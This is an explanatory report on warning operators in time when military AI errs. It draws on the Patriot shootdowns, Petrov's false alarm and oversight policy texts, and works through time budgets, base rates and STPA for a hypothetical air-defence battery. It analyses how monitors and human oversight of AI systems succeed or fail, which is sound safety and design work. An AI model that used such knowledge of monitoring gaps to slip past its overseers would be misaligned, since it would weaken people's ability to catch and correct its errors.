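# Warning operators in time when military AI goes wrong

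## What the requirement says and where it comes from

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort radar tracks, pick out objects in images, steer drones and recommend targets, and some air-defence weapons can fire without waiting for a person. These systems usually have an operator, who supervises them while they run and can stop or overrule them. Part of the operator's job is to catch errors the systems make, which is possible only if the operator learns of them early enough to act.

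An anomaly is a departure from how the system is meant to work. It can occur in the system's logic, its reading of its sensors or its behaviour. A monitor is the software or hardware that looks for anomalies, and an anomaly alert is the signal that the system itself may be wrong. The deadline is the last moment when the operator can still act to prevent the harm. An alert is useless if it comes after the deadline, or if the operator overlooks it or does not believe it.

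In a hypothetical air-defence battery, an AI labels the aircraft tracks on the radar and engages those it labels hostile unless the operator vetoes the engagement. On most days the operator has nothing to correct. But if the AI labels a friendly aircraft hostile, the operator must find out before the launch to be able to veto it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Something close to this happened twice in the Iraq war, both times with the Patriot, an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer identified an approaching object as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on the radars of air-defence units. The crew saw a missile symbol heading towards them and received no friendly identification from the object. The British board of inquiry estimated that they had about one minute to decide. They followed the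 system's recommendation and fired in self-defence. The object was a British Tornado fighter jet, and both of its crew died. Kelsey Atherton, a military technology journalist, retells the case from the British and American inquiries in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

The board named several causes, including the way the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the autonomous operation of the batteries and the absence of a friendly identification signal. Aircraft identify themselves as friendly through a coded radio exchange called IFF (identification friend or foe), and either the Tornado's transponder or the battery's ability to receive the reply had failed. The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. They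 therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the Patriot's classification.

In the other fatal incident, a Patriot identified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved the shot, and the pilot died. A 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, which Atherton cites, found that the operator had done so "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew lacked much of the information that could have corrected the system, a difference that matters for anyone designing a warning. The report's phrase leaves open whether a closer look would have shown the F/A-18 operator the mistake.

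In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and attributed it partly to planning. The army had expected heavy missile attacks, so it let the batteries run with a good deal of autonomy, which required the crews to trust the automation. The heavy attacks never came, but the sky was full of allied aircraft, and the crews were unable to question what the sensors reported. The panel recommended a protocol with more operator oversight and control of major system actions.

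The army changed its practice. By 2020 its manual had crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles the operator could choose either mode, and crews typically used the automatic one. The manual-mode rule protects a friendly jet as long as the system classifies it as an aircraft. But the system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and crews would still usually leave a track with either label to the automation.

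### From anomaly to effect

Between the start of an anomaly and the prevention of harm lies a chain of steps. In the invented battery it runs as follows.

| Step | What has to happen | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | The AI labels a friendly aircraft hostile | (the starting event) |
| Detection | The monitor picks up the error | The monitor looks only for hardware faults |
| Alert | A signal reaches the operator's console | The signal goes to a maintenance log |
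| Noticing | The operator sees or hears it | The operator is busy with another track |
| Understanding | The operator grasps that the label is in doubt | The operator takes it for one more warning about the aircraft |
| Decision | The operator chooses to veto | The operator trusts the label more than the alert |
| Action | The operator gives the veto | The control sits deep in a menu |
| Effect | The battery holds fire | The missile has already left |

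The seven steps after the anomaly have to succeed one after another, so their probabilities multiply. Write *p*₁ for the chance that the monitor detects the anomaly, *p*₂ for the chance that an alert follows once it has, and so on to *p*₇. Then

P(harm prevented, given an anomaly) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇.

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. In an invented example where every step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds in about 70 per cent of cases. A perfect monitor raises that to only about 74 per cent. If the operator notices only half the alerts, the chain succeeds about 39 per cent of the time even with the perfect monitor. If the operator notices none of them, the chain always fails, however reliable the other steps are. All the steps must also finish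 before the deadline.

In the Tornado case, the chain seems to have broken at the start. The system produced a wrong label, and in Atherton's account, no signal warned the crew that it might be wrong. IFF or the link to headquarters could have corrected it from outside, but neither did. In the F/A-18 case, going by the same account, the failure seems to have come later, at the steps of understanding and decision.

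Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cover much the same ground for AI in general in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when action is needed to mitigate risk, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task. The overseer cannot observe an error directly and must infer it from cues, such as an output that breaks a rule of the domain, a low confidence estimate or a mismatch with an outside benchmark. Evidence from these cues accumulates until it warrants intervening.

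Three conditions must hold for that to work. First, the cues must be available. Gaube and colleagues include timeliness in this condition, since delayed cues leave less time to intervene, and cues in separate systems are harder to use. Second, the overseer must detect the cues, which poor interfaces, short display times, lapses of attention and gaps in training can prevent. Third, the overseer must interpret them correctly, which depends on prior beliefs, experience and how serious the consequences of a wrong intervention seem. Two further conditions concern intervention. The overseer must be able to act, which requires authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances.

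The scheme from Gaube and colleagues closely matches the chain, except in how it uses the word "detection". They use it for a person noticing a cue, whereas in the chain it means the monitor's work, which falls under their heading of availability. Under their scheme, the Tornado crew lacked cues, and the F/A-18 operator either interpreted the cues poorly or never attended to them.

The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, and it builds on earlier work on people and automation. Its template has been tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. These trials help show whether people can use the template to describe an oversight arrangement and find gaps in it. They do not measure whether overseers then catch more errors, and none of the four fields is military. For a weapon, the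 framework is best used as a checklist of what can go wrong. It includes a blunt warning, which the Patriot crews would have recognised, that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

### Anomaly alerts and threat alerts

An anomaly in the logic occurs when the software draws a wrong conclusion from sound data. The Tornado looks like such a case, since the board of inquiry listed the Patriot's method of classification among the causes, and a jet flying fast towards a battery can fit rules written for missiles. An anomaly of sensor reading occurs when the data are wrong because of jamming, glare or a decoy. An anomaly in behaviour occurs when the system acts in a way it is not expected to. The invented battery would show one if it fired after the operator's veto, even if its radar data and label were correct. A single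 fault can lead from a bad reading to a wrong label to a wrongful shot, and the later the monitor detects it, the less time remains to act.

An operator at a weapon console already receives many alerts, but nearly all of them are threat alerts, which signal that the system has detected something dangerous. They don't indicate whether the system is working properly, and a malfunctioning system can produce false ones.

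On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. A siren sounded, and the system rated its report as highly reliable. These were all alerts about a threat, and nothing on the consoles suggested that the system was wrong. Its satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the exhaust of rising missiles, an anomaly in the sensor readings. Petrov told his superiors that the warning was false. He later said he had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust such a new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing.

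Petrov's judgement deserves the tributes it often gets, but the system's design was alarming because nothing on the screen gave him a reason to doubt the warning. His doubts came from his general knowledge and from other instruments, so the screen would not have held back a more obedient officer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, no second sensor that disagreed, and no widely shared assumption about how many missiles to expect in an attack.

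In the hypothetical battery, a threat alert gives the operator a reason to let the engagement proceed, while an anomaly alert gives a reason to veto it. Both may concern the same track in the same few seconds. If they sound alike, or if the anomaly alert is a small mark beside a large red symbol, the operator may well mistake the warning about the system for further evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

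### Hits, misses and the base rate

Psychologists and engineers describe a monitor's performance using terms from signal detection theory. A hit is an alert when there is an anomaly, a miss is an anomaly that raises no alert, and a false alarm is an alert when there is no anomaly. In the remaining case, nothing is wrong and the monitor stays silent, and a good system spends nearly all its time in that state.

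How useful an alert is to the person who hears it also depends on the base rate, which is how often real anomalies occur, and on precision, which is the share of alerts that are true. When the base rate is low, even an accurate detector can have very low precision, though people tend to assume its precision is high.

The Patriot's record shows why, although it concerns threat labels and not anomaly alerts. Brookings, citing the Defense Science Board, reports that the first thirty days of combat included nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. The board gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1. A hypothetical classifier that recognised all nine attacks and mislabelled one sortie in a thousand as a missile would be right about aircraft 99.9 per cent of the time. That error rate is invented and is not an estimate of the real Patriot's. The classifier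 would still produce 41 false missile labels and nine true ones, so only 18 per cent of its missile labels would be correct. To raise that share, known as precision, to 90 per cent, it could mislabel only one of the 41,000 sorties.

Not every sortie passed in front of a Patriot battery, so the imbalance at any one console was probably smaller. It was still large enough to invalidate the planners' assumption that whatever looked like a missile would be one. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which would be considered highly reliable in many fields, but two for only nine attacks is a terrible record.

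Anomalies in a well-tested weapon are presumably rare too, so the same arithmetic applies to the monitor's alerts. Even if the monitor misses few anomalies and its false alarm rate seems low, most of its alerts can still be false. Researchers study how this affects operators' responses under the name "alarm fatigue".

### The official wording

Official requirements for early, hard-to-miss warnings are more limited than a designer might expect. The most detailed military text is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It governs how the American armed forces develop and use weapons that can select or engage targets with some independence.

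Its clause on interfaces has three requirements. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by clearly indicating which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must provide "transparent feedback on system status". It must also provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. The second requirement can be read broadly, so that a fault in the AI counts as part of the system's status and the operator has to be told about it. But it can also be read so that a light that stays green whenever the computer is running is enough, even if the computer is misclassifying targets. Under that reading, a battery could meet all three requirements and still shoot down another Tornado.

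The directive also incorporates the five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. Under the "Governable" principle, the department undertakes to engineer AI capabilities with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This comes closer to requiring a monitor, but the AI capability itself does the detecting, and no further clause requires that a person be told what it detects.

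The directive's glossary defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, the class to which the invented battery belongs, as one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This in effect sets a deadline for the operator's intervention. The need for a timely warning is an inference from that deadline, since an operator can hardly stop a failing weapon in time without knowing in time that it is failing. The definition could also be met without a warning if an attentive operator noticed the failure unaided, or if a separate mechanism stopped the weapon on its own. Relying on the operator to notice seems unreliable, judging by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who took part in the army's study of the Patriot incidents. Atherton quotes him as saying that humans are "very poor" at the monitoring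 and intervention that supervising automation demands. The directive does leave room for a separate mechanism, since it requires a weapon that cannot keep an engagement within its operators' intentions to end the engagement or ask for further input.

The Department of Defense does require a slower kind of monitoring elsewhere. Before the services field certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that a regime exists to identify changes in the operational environment, the data inputs and the use of the system that could contribute to failures. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour, so "timely" here applies to repairs. This is what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which works over days or weeks to prevent future harm, as distinct from real-time oversight, which halts a single wrong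 output.

The review exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior approval when they are for the local defence of manned installations or platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, and their targets are materiel and not people. The invented battery might well qualify. The interface clause would still bind it, but the extra check would not apply, even though this is the class of weapon where the operator has the least time to act.

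The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. The definition expressly excludes "never engaging targets", so an anomaly alert that stops the battery too often would also fail the department's standard.

NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, closely follow the American wording on governability and add a call for appropriate human-machine interaction. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is not legally binding. It repeats the call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and the ability to respond, for example by switching the system off. It also says states should train personnel well enough to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking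 it. Such training addresses the F/A-18 operator's failing quite directly, but it would have done little for the Tornado crew.

The fullest wording on anomalies comes from a civilian law, the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor their operation, detect and address anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and halt the system in a safe state. A safe state is a condition, such as holding fire, that the system can enter without the operator. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not bind the battery. It would also be an incomplete model for a military requirement, because it does not specify how soon or how conspicuously a system should help overseers find anomalies.

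A United Nations group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. In its 2019 guiding principles, the group said that the interaction between people and machines should keep the use of such weapons lawful, and that states should build risk assessment and mitigation into design and testing. In its 2023 report, it listed limits on targets, duration and area, as well as training and instructions for operators. These measures are sensible, and most take effect before the weapon is switched on.

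| Text | Finding anomalies | Informing the operator | Stopping the system | Timely or noticeable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | AI able to detect unintended consequences | Understandable interface, feedback on status | Clear deactivation procedures | Not explicit; time limit on the intervention only |
| NATO principles (2021) | Ability to detect unintended consequences | Appropriate human-machine interaction | Disengagement or deactivation | No |
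| Political Declaration (2023) | Ability to detect unintended consequences | Training against automation bias | Disengagement or deactivation | No |
| UN expert group (2019 and 2023) | Risk assessment in design and testing | Training and instructions | Limits on targets, duration and area | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (military systems exempt) | Overseers able to detect anomalies | Awareness of limits and of automation bias | Halt in a safe state | No |

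Some of this may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, places the announcement on a Friday in early June, so the update was due in early September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. It may have issued a revision without publicity, but until one appears, designers have to work with the 2023 wording.

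Other American guidance is moving towards arrangements like the invented battery's. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always remains in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if the doctrine's forecast is right, more people will have the job the Patriot crews had, watching a system that acts unless they object.

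No treaty will fill the gap soon. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that a majority of countries wanted binding rules, that the United States and Russia opposed them, and that some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The Convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* gives 2028 as the target for a possible accord. The conference president expects the talks to separate weapons that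 states can prohibit from those they can only regulate. A rule on warnings to operators, if anyone proposes one, would fall under regulation.

Until then, the battery's designer has to write the missing sentence. It might read: "When the AI's labelling does not work as intended, the operator shall receive a signal, distinct from any threat alert, early enough to notice it, understand it and veto the engagement before launch." An inspector could test a battery against that sentence once someone defines "early enough" in seconds.

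## Working out how much time the operator has

A warning is early enough if the operator can finish responding to it before the deadline. To check this, a designer needs to know the time budget, which runs from the start of the anomaly to the deadline, and how long each step of the response takes. The designer starts with the budget because the weapon and the tactical situation largely determine it before anyone designs a warning.

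### Finding the deadline

Where the deadline falls depends on what happens if the operator does nothing.

The hypothetical battery fires unless the operator vetoes. The veto must reach the launcher before the missile launches, so the deadline is the launch, and the operator has to press the button slightly earlier. If the crew could order a missile to destroy itself in flight, the deadline would be some seconds later, but a designer should count on those seconds only if trials have shown that the order works.

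Other systems need the operator's consent before they act, so the warning must arrive before the operator gives it. In principle the operator can take as long as necessary, because nothing happens in the meantime. But the operator can't wait when a weapon is incoming, and may approve requests quickly out of habit. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an opinion piece that argues for binding rules, Hehir (2026) writes that operators in Gaza spent mere seconds verifying a target before they approved the strike. If an operator usually consents five seconds after a request appears, a monitor that needs ten seconds will be late, even though the system would have waited. It is safer for the monitor to finish its checks before the request appears.

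Governments know that an operator's quick approval is a weak safeguard. An American delegation to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment" over the use of force (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions involving AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

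If the AI only advises, the warning must arrive before someone acts on the advice. That moment can be hard to identify because the advice may be passed on to others. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), a student's opinion piece, summarises press reports on the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, for which American investigators believe US forces were responsible. A preliminary Pentagon review found that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error about the location, and a former defence official said the site had likely been on American target lists for years. It is unclear whether targeting software nominated the school, so the case may not involve an AI anomaly. But bad advice from an AI could stay on a target list for just as long. A warning on the first analyst's console would not reach the officer who approves the strike years later unless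 it stayed attached to the target's entry on the list.

The start of the budget needs the same care as its end. In the battery, the budget starts when the AI labels a friendly aircraft hostile, and the launch follows 40 seconds later. For an aircraft flying towards an air-defence unit, a rough formula is

time budget = (distance at labelling − distance at launch) ÷ closing speed.

An aircraft closing at 250 metres per second covers 10 kilometres in 40 seconds, and one closing at twice that speed covers it in 20. The designer therefore has to decide which aircraft the warning must work for, and should use the shortest time among them. That time is 40 seconds if none of them closes faster than 250 metres per second.

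An anomaly can also begin well before the wrong label. If the radar drifted out of calibration ten minutes earlier and the drift caused the error, the time available would be ten minutes and 40 seconds. Monitoring the calibration could give the operator all of that time, while monitoring only the labels would leave the last 40 seconds.

### Fitting the response into the budget

The steps of the response follow one another, so their times add up. The operator can prevent the harm only if

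detection delay + display + noticing + understanding and deciding + acting + system response ≤ time budget.

Detection delay runs from the start of the anomaly to the monitor's alert. Display is the time the alert takes to reach the console. Noticing ends when the operator turns to the alert, understanding and deciding ends when the operator chooses what to do, and acting ends when the operator presses the button. System response is the time the battery then takes to cancel the launch.

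The invented battery has these times, in seconds:

| Step | Typical operator | Slow operator |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 1 | 1 |
| Noticing | 4 | 9 |
| Understanding and deciding | 15 | 25 |
| Acting | 2 | 2 |
| System response | 1 | 1 |
| Total after the monitor's alert | 23 | 38 |
| Left for detection, out of 40 | 17 | 2 |

With typical operators, the monitor has 17 seconds to find the wrong label. It could track the aircraft over several radar sweeps, or wait for a second sensor to confirm or contradict the first. With slow operators, it has 2 seconds and may have to rely on a single reading. Reporting on so little evidence tends to raise more false alarms, a tradeoff to consider when choosing the alert threshold.

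The largest saving is likely to come from understanding and deciding, which takes a typical operator 15 of the 23 seconds. Display, acting and system response together take only 4 seconds. But small savings still matter when operators are slow. If a dedicated veto button cut the time for acting from 2 seconds to 1, the monitor would have 3 seconds instead of 2.

The operator does not need to fully diagnose the fault in the time available, because doubting the AI's label is enough for a veto. Finding out why the AI mislabelled the aircraft can wait until the battery is holding fire. A procedure that requires the operator to identify the fault first would waste seconds.

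### Why slow responses set the requirement

If the designer uses the typical times and accepts a monitor that takes exactly 17 seconds, a typical operator would finish just as the time ran out, and anyone slower would be late. If "typical" means the median, roughly half the vetoes would fail, leaving about half the friendly aircraft that the AI mislabelled in danger, even though the average response time would look acceptable in a report.

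Slow responses are also likely to cluster, because operators are slower when they are tired or when several tracks need attention at once. An AI also has the most chances to mislabel a friendly aircraft when the sky is crowded. The operator may therefore be slowest when a warning is most likely to be needed, and a requirement based on response times from quiet periods would not account for this.

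But adding up the slow values for every step can be too pessimistic. Suppose operators exceed the slow value for noticing on one occasion in 20, and the slow value for deciding equally often. If the two times vary independently, operators exceed both on only one occasion in 400. The 38-second total is the sum of the two slow values, so operators take longer than that on fewer than one occasion in 20.

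A rough calculation gives a better figure. The slow value is 5 seconds above the typical one for noticing and 10 seconds above it for deciding. If the two times are independent and roughly normally distributed, these margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, √(5² + 10²), which is about 11 seconds instead of the 15 given by simple addition. The slow total is then about 34 seconds, which leaves the monitor about 6 seconds instead of 2. Real response times usually have a long tail of very slow responses, but a long-tailed (lognormal) distribution with the same typical and slow values gives nearly the same total here.

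For two steps that are not independent, the combined margin is

√(5² + 10² + 2*r* × 5 × 10),

where *r* is the correlation between them, from 0 if the times are unrelated to 1 if they rise and fall together.

| Correlation between noticing and deciding | Slow total | Left for detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 34 s | about 6 s |
| 0.5 | about 36 s | about 4 s |
| 1 | 38 s | 2 s |

Fatigue and workload probably slow both steps at once, so the true figure is likely between those in the first and last rows. The surest way to find it is to time the whole response, from alert to veto, many times under realistic load. This measures the slow total directly, without assuming a correlation. Until such data exist, the prudent choice is to plan for 2 seconds.

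Sometimes no monitor can be fast enough. A typical operator needs 23 seconds, so with a budget of 20 they would be late even if the monitor raised its alert instantly. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, which includes an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which they describe as the trust one can have in its performance. In a battery with a 20-second budget, the operator would nominally have direct control but too little time to use it. Safety would depend on the AI being right, or on automatic action such as holding fire when the monitor raises an alert.

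### What is known about human response times

The times in the battery example are invented, and a real designer would have to replace them with measurements. Research on partly automated cars is an obvious source. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, often doing another task, while the car drives itself. When the car signals that the volunteer must take over, the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to grip the wheel, brake or steer. The first response usually comes within seconds.

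Gupta recalls Stanford research which found that drivers who take over from automation need a measurable period to readapt before they steer safely. A driver's first response therefore does not mean that the driver is back in control. A weapon console trial that timed only the first key press would have the same problem, because an operator who silences an alert after two seconds has noticed it but may not have understood it.

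Driving data apply only partly to the battery. A driver who looks up can usually see what is wrong, and the right response is nearly always to take the wheel. The battery's operator sees a symbol on a screen, which looks the same whether its label is right or wrong. To tell which, the operator may have to check the aircraft's route, height and identification signal. The driving studies are therefore most useful for noticing and acting, which take up 6 of the typical operator's 23 seconds, and are a poor guide to the 15 seconds of understanding and deciding. Even at noticing, a weapons crew could be faster or slower than drivers, because it has more training than most drivers but also more alerts competing for its attention.

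*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) comes closer to the deciding step, because it tested what people do with wrong advice when time is short. The experiment used reasoning puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

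The 485 participants, some in a university laboratory and the rest online, each attempted seven puzzles. They could consult an AI assistant on all but one, which was placed at random in the sequence. The assistant gave the right answer on some puzzles and a confident wrong one on others. About half the participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the others had no limit. Shaw and Nave counted an answer as wrong if the time ran out.

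Gupta, writing about military AI, reports that the odds of giving in to a wrong answer rather than rejecting it were about three times as high with the time limit as without it. That is close to what the researchers found, but it does not mean that three times as many people followed the faulty AI. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, those with the limit followed it 72.3 per cent of the time, and those without the limit followed it 74.6 per cent of the time.

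The tripled odds come from a pooled analysis of three experiments with 1,372 participants. Shaw and Nave sorted responses to wrong advice by whether the participant followed it, rejected it and answered correctly, or rejected it and answered wrongly. Under the time limit, the share who rejected it and answered correctly fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2 per cent, while the share who rejected it and answered wrongly rose by about 8 points to 13.8 per cent. Participants went from following the advice about four times for every correct rejection to about 13 times, mostly because correct rejections fell. The estimate is very uncertain. The odds ratio was 3.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a nearly tenfold increase in the odds.

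The pooled shares imply that people under the time limit followed wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72.3 per cent in the single experiment. The two analyses may have treated answers that ran out of time differently. Either way, the limit seems to have impaired people's corrections more than it increased how often they followed the advice.

This matters less for a veto than for a puzzle, because the battery's operator has only two choices, and vetoing a wrong label saves the aircraft even if the operator's reasoning is muddled. If all rejections of wrong advice count as successes, the success rate falls only from about 24 per cent to about 20 per cent under the time limit. Rejecting correct advice may be the greater concern. Participants followed correct advice 67.4 per cent of the time with the limit and 80.3 per cent without it, though answers that ran out of time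 may account for some of the drop. An operator who did the same would sometimes veto the engagement of an aircraft that really was hostile.

Participants with no time limit still followed wrong advice about three times in four, so more time alone would not make operators catch errors. In another experiment, a small payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. A battery's operators would seldom get such feedback in service because anomalies are rare, but exercises could provide it.

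The participants were not trained crews, and none was defending a position against aircraft. More importantly, nothing warned them when the assistant was wrong, which put them in much the same position as the Patriot crew that was given a false label for the Tornado. The experiment therefore cannot show how they would have responded to an anomaly alert. It supports giving operators such an alert, but it does not show how long they need to decide.

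### Accidents without a known time budget

Accident reports often leave out the times that a designer needs to work out how quickly military operators respond. On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California during a US Navy test when the uncrewed boat's engine came on. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The support boat's captain went into the water, and rescuers recovered him. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson says a preliminary investigation indicated that the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

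The source of the command is unclear. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the cause was human or technical. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* states that a person sent the command. Reuters quotes an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, who blamed software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software.

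The length of the time budget is just as unclear. Hehir writes that the drone capsized the support boat after escaping human control for only three minutes, but neither the Navy's statement nor the Reuters report gives a duration. Even if three minutes is right, the budget may have been shorter, because it would run from when the engine came on to the last moment when stopping it could still have saved the support boat. A towed boat starts only a tow line's length from the boat it can capsize, so the budget may have been only seconds. A warning designed around a three-minute budget could arrive after the captain was in the water.

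A second accident followed a few weeks later, again off California. Reuters, citing videos and people familiar with the programme, reports that one drone boat stalled unexpectedly and another hit its side and went over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The officials already knew something was wrong with the first boat, so another alert about it would hardly have helped. They needed to stop or divert the second boat before looking for the cause. This suggests that an alert for a stalled boat should prompt a quick protective step first, then diagnosis.

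In November 2013, a malfunctioning drone hit the US warship *Chancellorsville* off southern California, injuring two sailors and causing $30 million in damage. According to Fox News' *Navy says human error partly to blame in drone crash*, the Navy's report found that the control tower had been slow to react and recommended administrative action against the captain and three crew members for not doing enough to stop the drone. Those conclusions may well have been fair, but to tell a slow crew from one that never had enough time, investigators need to know when the anomaly began, when each person learned of it and when the last chance to act passed. If the system recorded those moments automatically, the designer would have measured times, rather than guesses, from every accident and near miss.

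### Four indicators for a first check

A force with dozens of AI systems cannot measure operator response times for all of them at once, so it needs a way to decide which to measure first. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) propose four indicators of whether people can intervene in time.

| Indicator | What it measures | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Time between the AI's output and a significant effect | Order of magnitude, such as seconds, minutes or hours |
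| Observability | How well people can see the system's relevant inner state | 0 (a black box) to 5 (trivial to understand) |
| Human attention | How much time an operator spends monitoring when nothing seems wrong | Hours per day, or the interval between checks |
| Correctability | How well an operator can manage the failure | 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial) |

The indicators loosely match the parts of the inequality. Time delay roughly indicates how much time is available. Better observability should shorten detection and understanding, attention should shorten noticing, and correctability covers acting and the system's response. Williams and Yampolskiy rate correctability as high if people can switch the AI off without disrupting the wider system, or if a backup can take over quickly. They single out fast, tightly connected systems such as automated share trading, which can go from seeming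 normal to catastrophe before operators realise anything is wrong.

For the towed drone boat, the indicators would have prompted testers to ask before the test whether people nearby could tell at once that the engine was live, whether anyone was watching for that, and whether anyone on the support boat could stop it. The Navy did not answer these questions in its short statement.

For the battery, the ratings are less informative. Its operator may score highly on attention by watching the console for a whole shift, yet still take nine seconds to notice an alert. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that operators become less attentive as automation increases, which counting hours would not measure. Correctability is hard to express as one number because a veto is easy to give before the launch but has no effect afterwards. Budgets of 20 and 40 seconds would both count as "seconds", although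 20 seconds is too short even for the battery's typical operator.

The scheme draws on theories of industrial accidents and is illustrated with case studies. It is therefore a reasonable list of things to ask about, but this is not evidence that a high score predicts timely intervention. It is most useful for deciding which systems to examine first. A system whose errors take days to do harm can probably wait, while one whose delay is recorded as "seconds" should have its full response timed before anyone relies on its operator.

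## Choosing which anomalies to monitor, and how

An air-defence system produces more data than any monitor can check in a few seconds, so the designer has to decide which signs of trouble to look for. The designer is more likely to find a useful sign by starting from the harm to be prevented and working backwards. This takes longer than starting with what the software already records, such as processor load or network errors, but those readings can all be normal while the system labels a friendly jet hostile.

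### Working back from the harm

Safety engineers have a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a loss of control over a whole system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt it to systems that contain AI. They argue that older methods suit machines that fail because a part breaks, whereas an AI can work exactly as trained and still cause harm. Here is one pass through the method for the invented battery.

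The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that can lead to those losses. One loss is the death of a friendly aircrew, and its hazard is a friendly aircraft labeled hostile and about to come within launch range. Another is a successful attack on the site the battery defends, and its hazard is a battery that holds fire while a hostile aircraft approaches. Because the list includes both losses, the designer can't make the battery look safe by choosing monitors that constantly stop it from firing.

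Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who can command what and what feedback each receives. In the battery, the AI labels tracks using the radar and the IFF replies, and it orders launches. The operator can veto a launch but knows only what the console shows. If the drawing has only one arrow from the AI to the operator, and it carries only the label, the analyst can see that the operator has no way to learn that the label is wrong.

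The analyst then takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard. For the veto there are four main possibilities.

| How the action becomes unsafe | In the invented battery |
|---|---|
| The operator does not take it | The battery fires at a friendly aircraft |
| The operator takes it when it does harm | The battery holds fire against a hostile aircraft |
| The operator intervenes too late | The veto reaches the launcher after the launch |
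| The operator ends it too soon | The operator lifts the veto while the label is still wrong |

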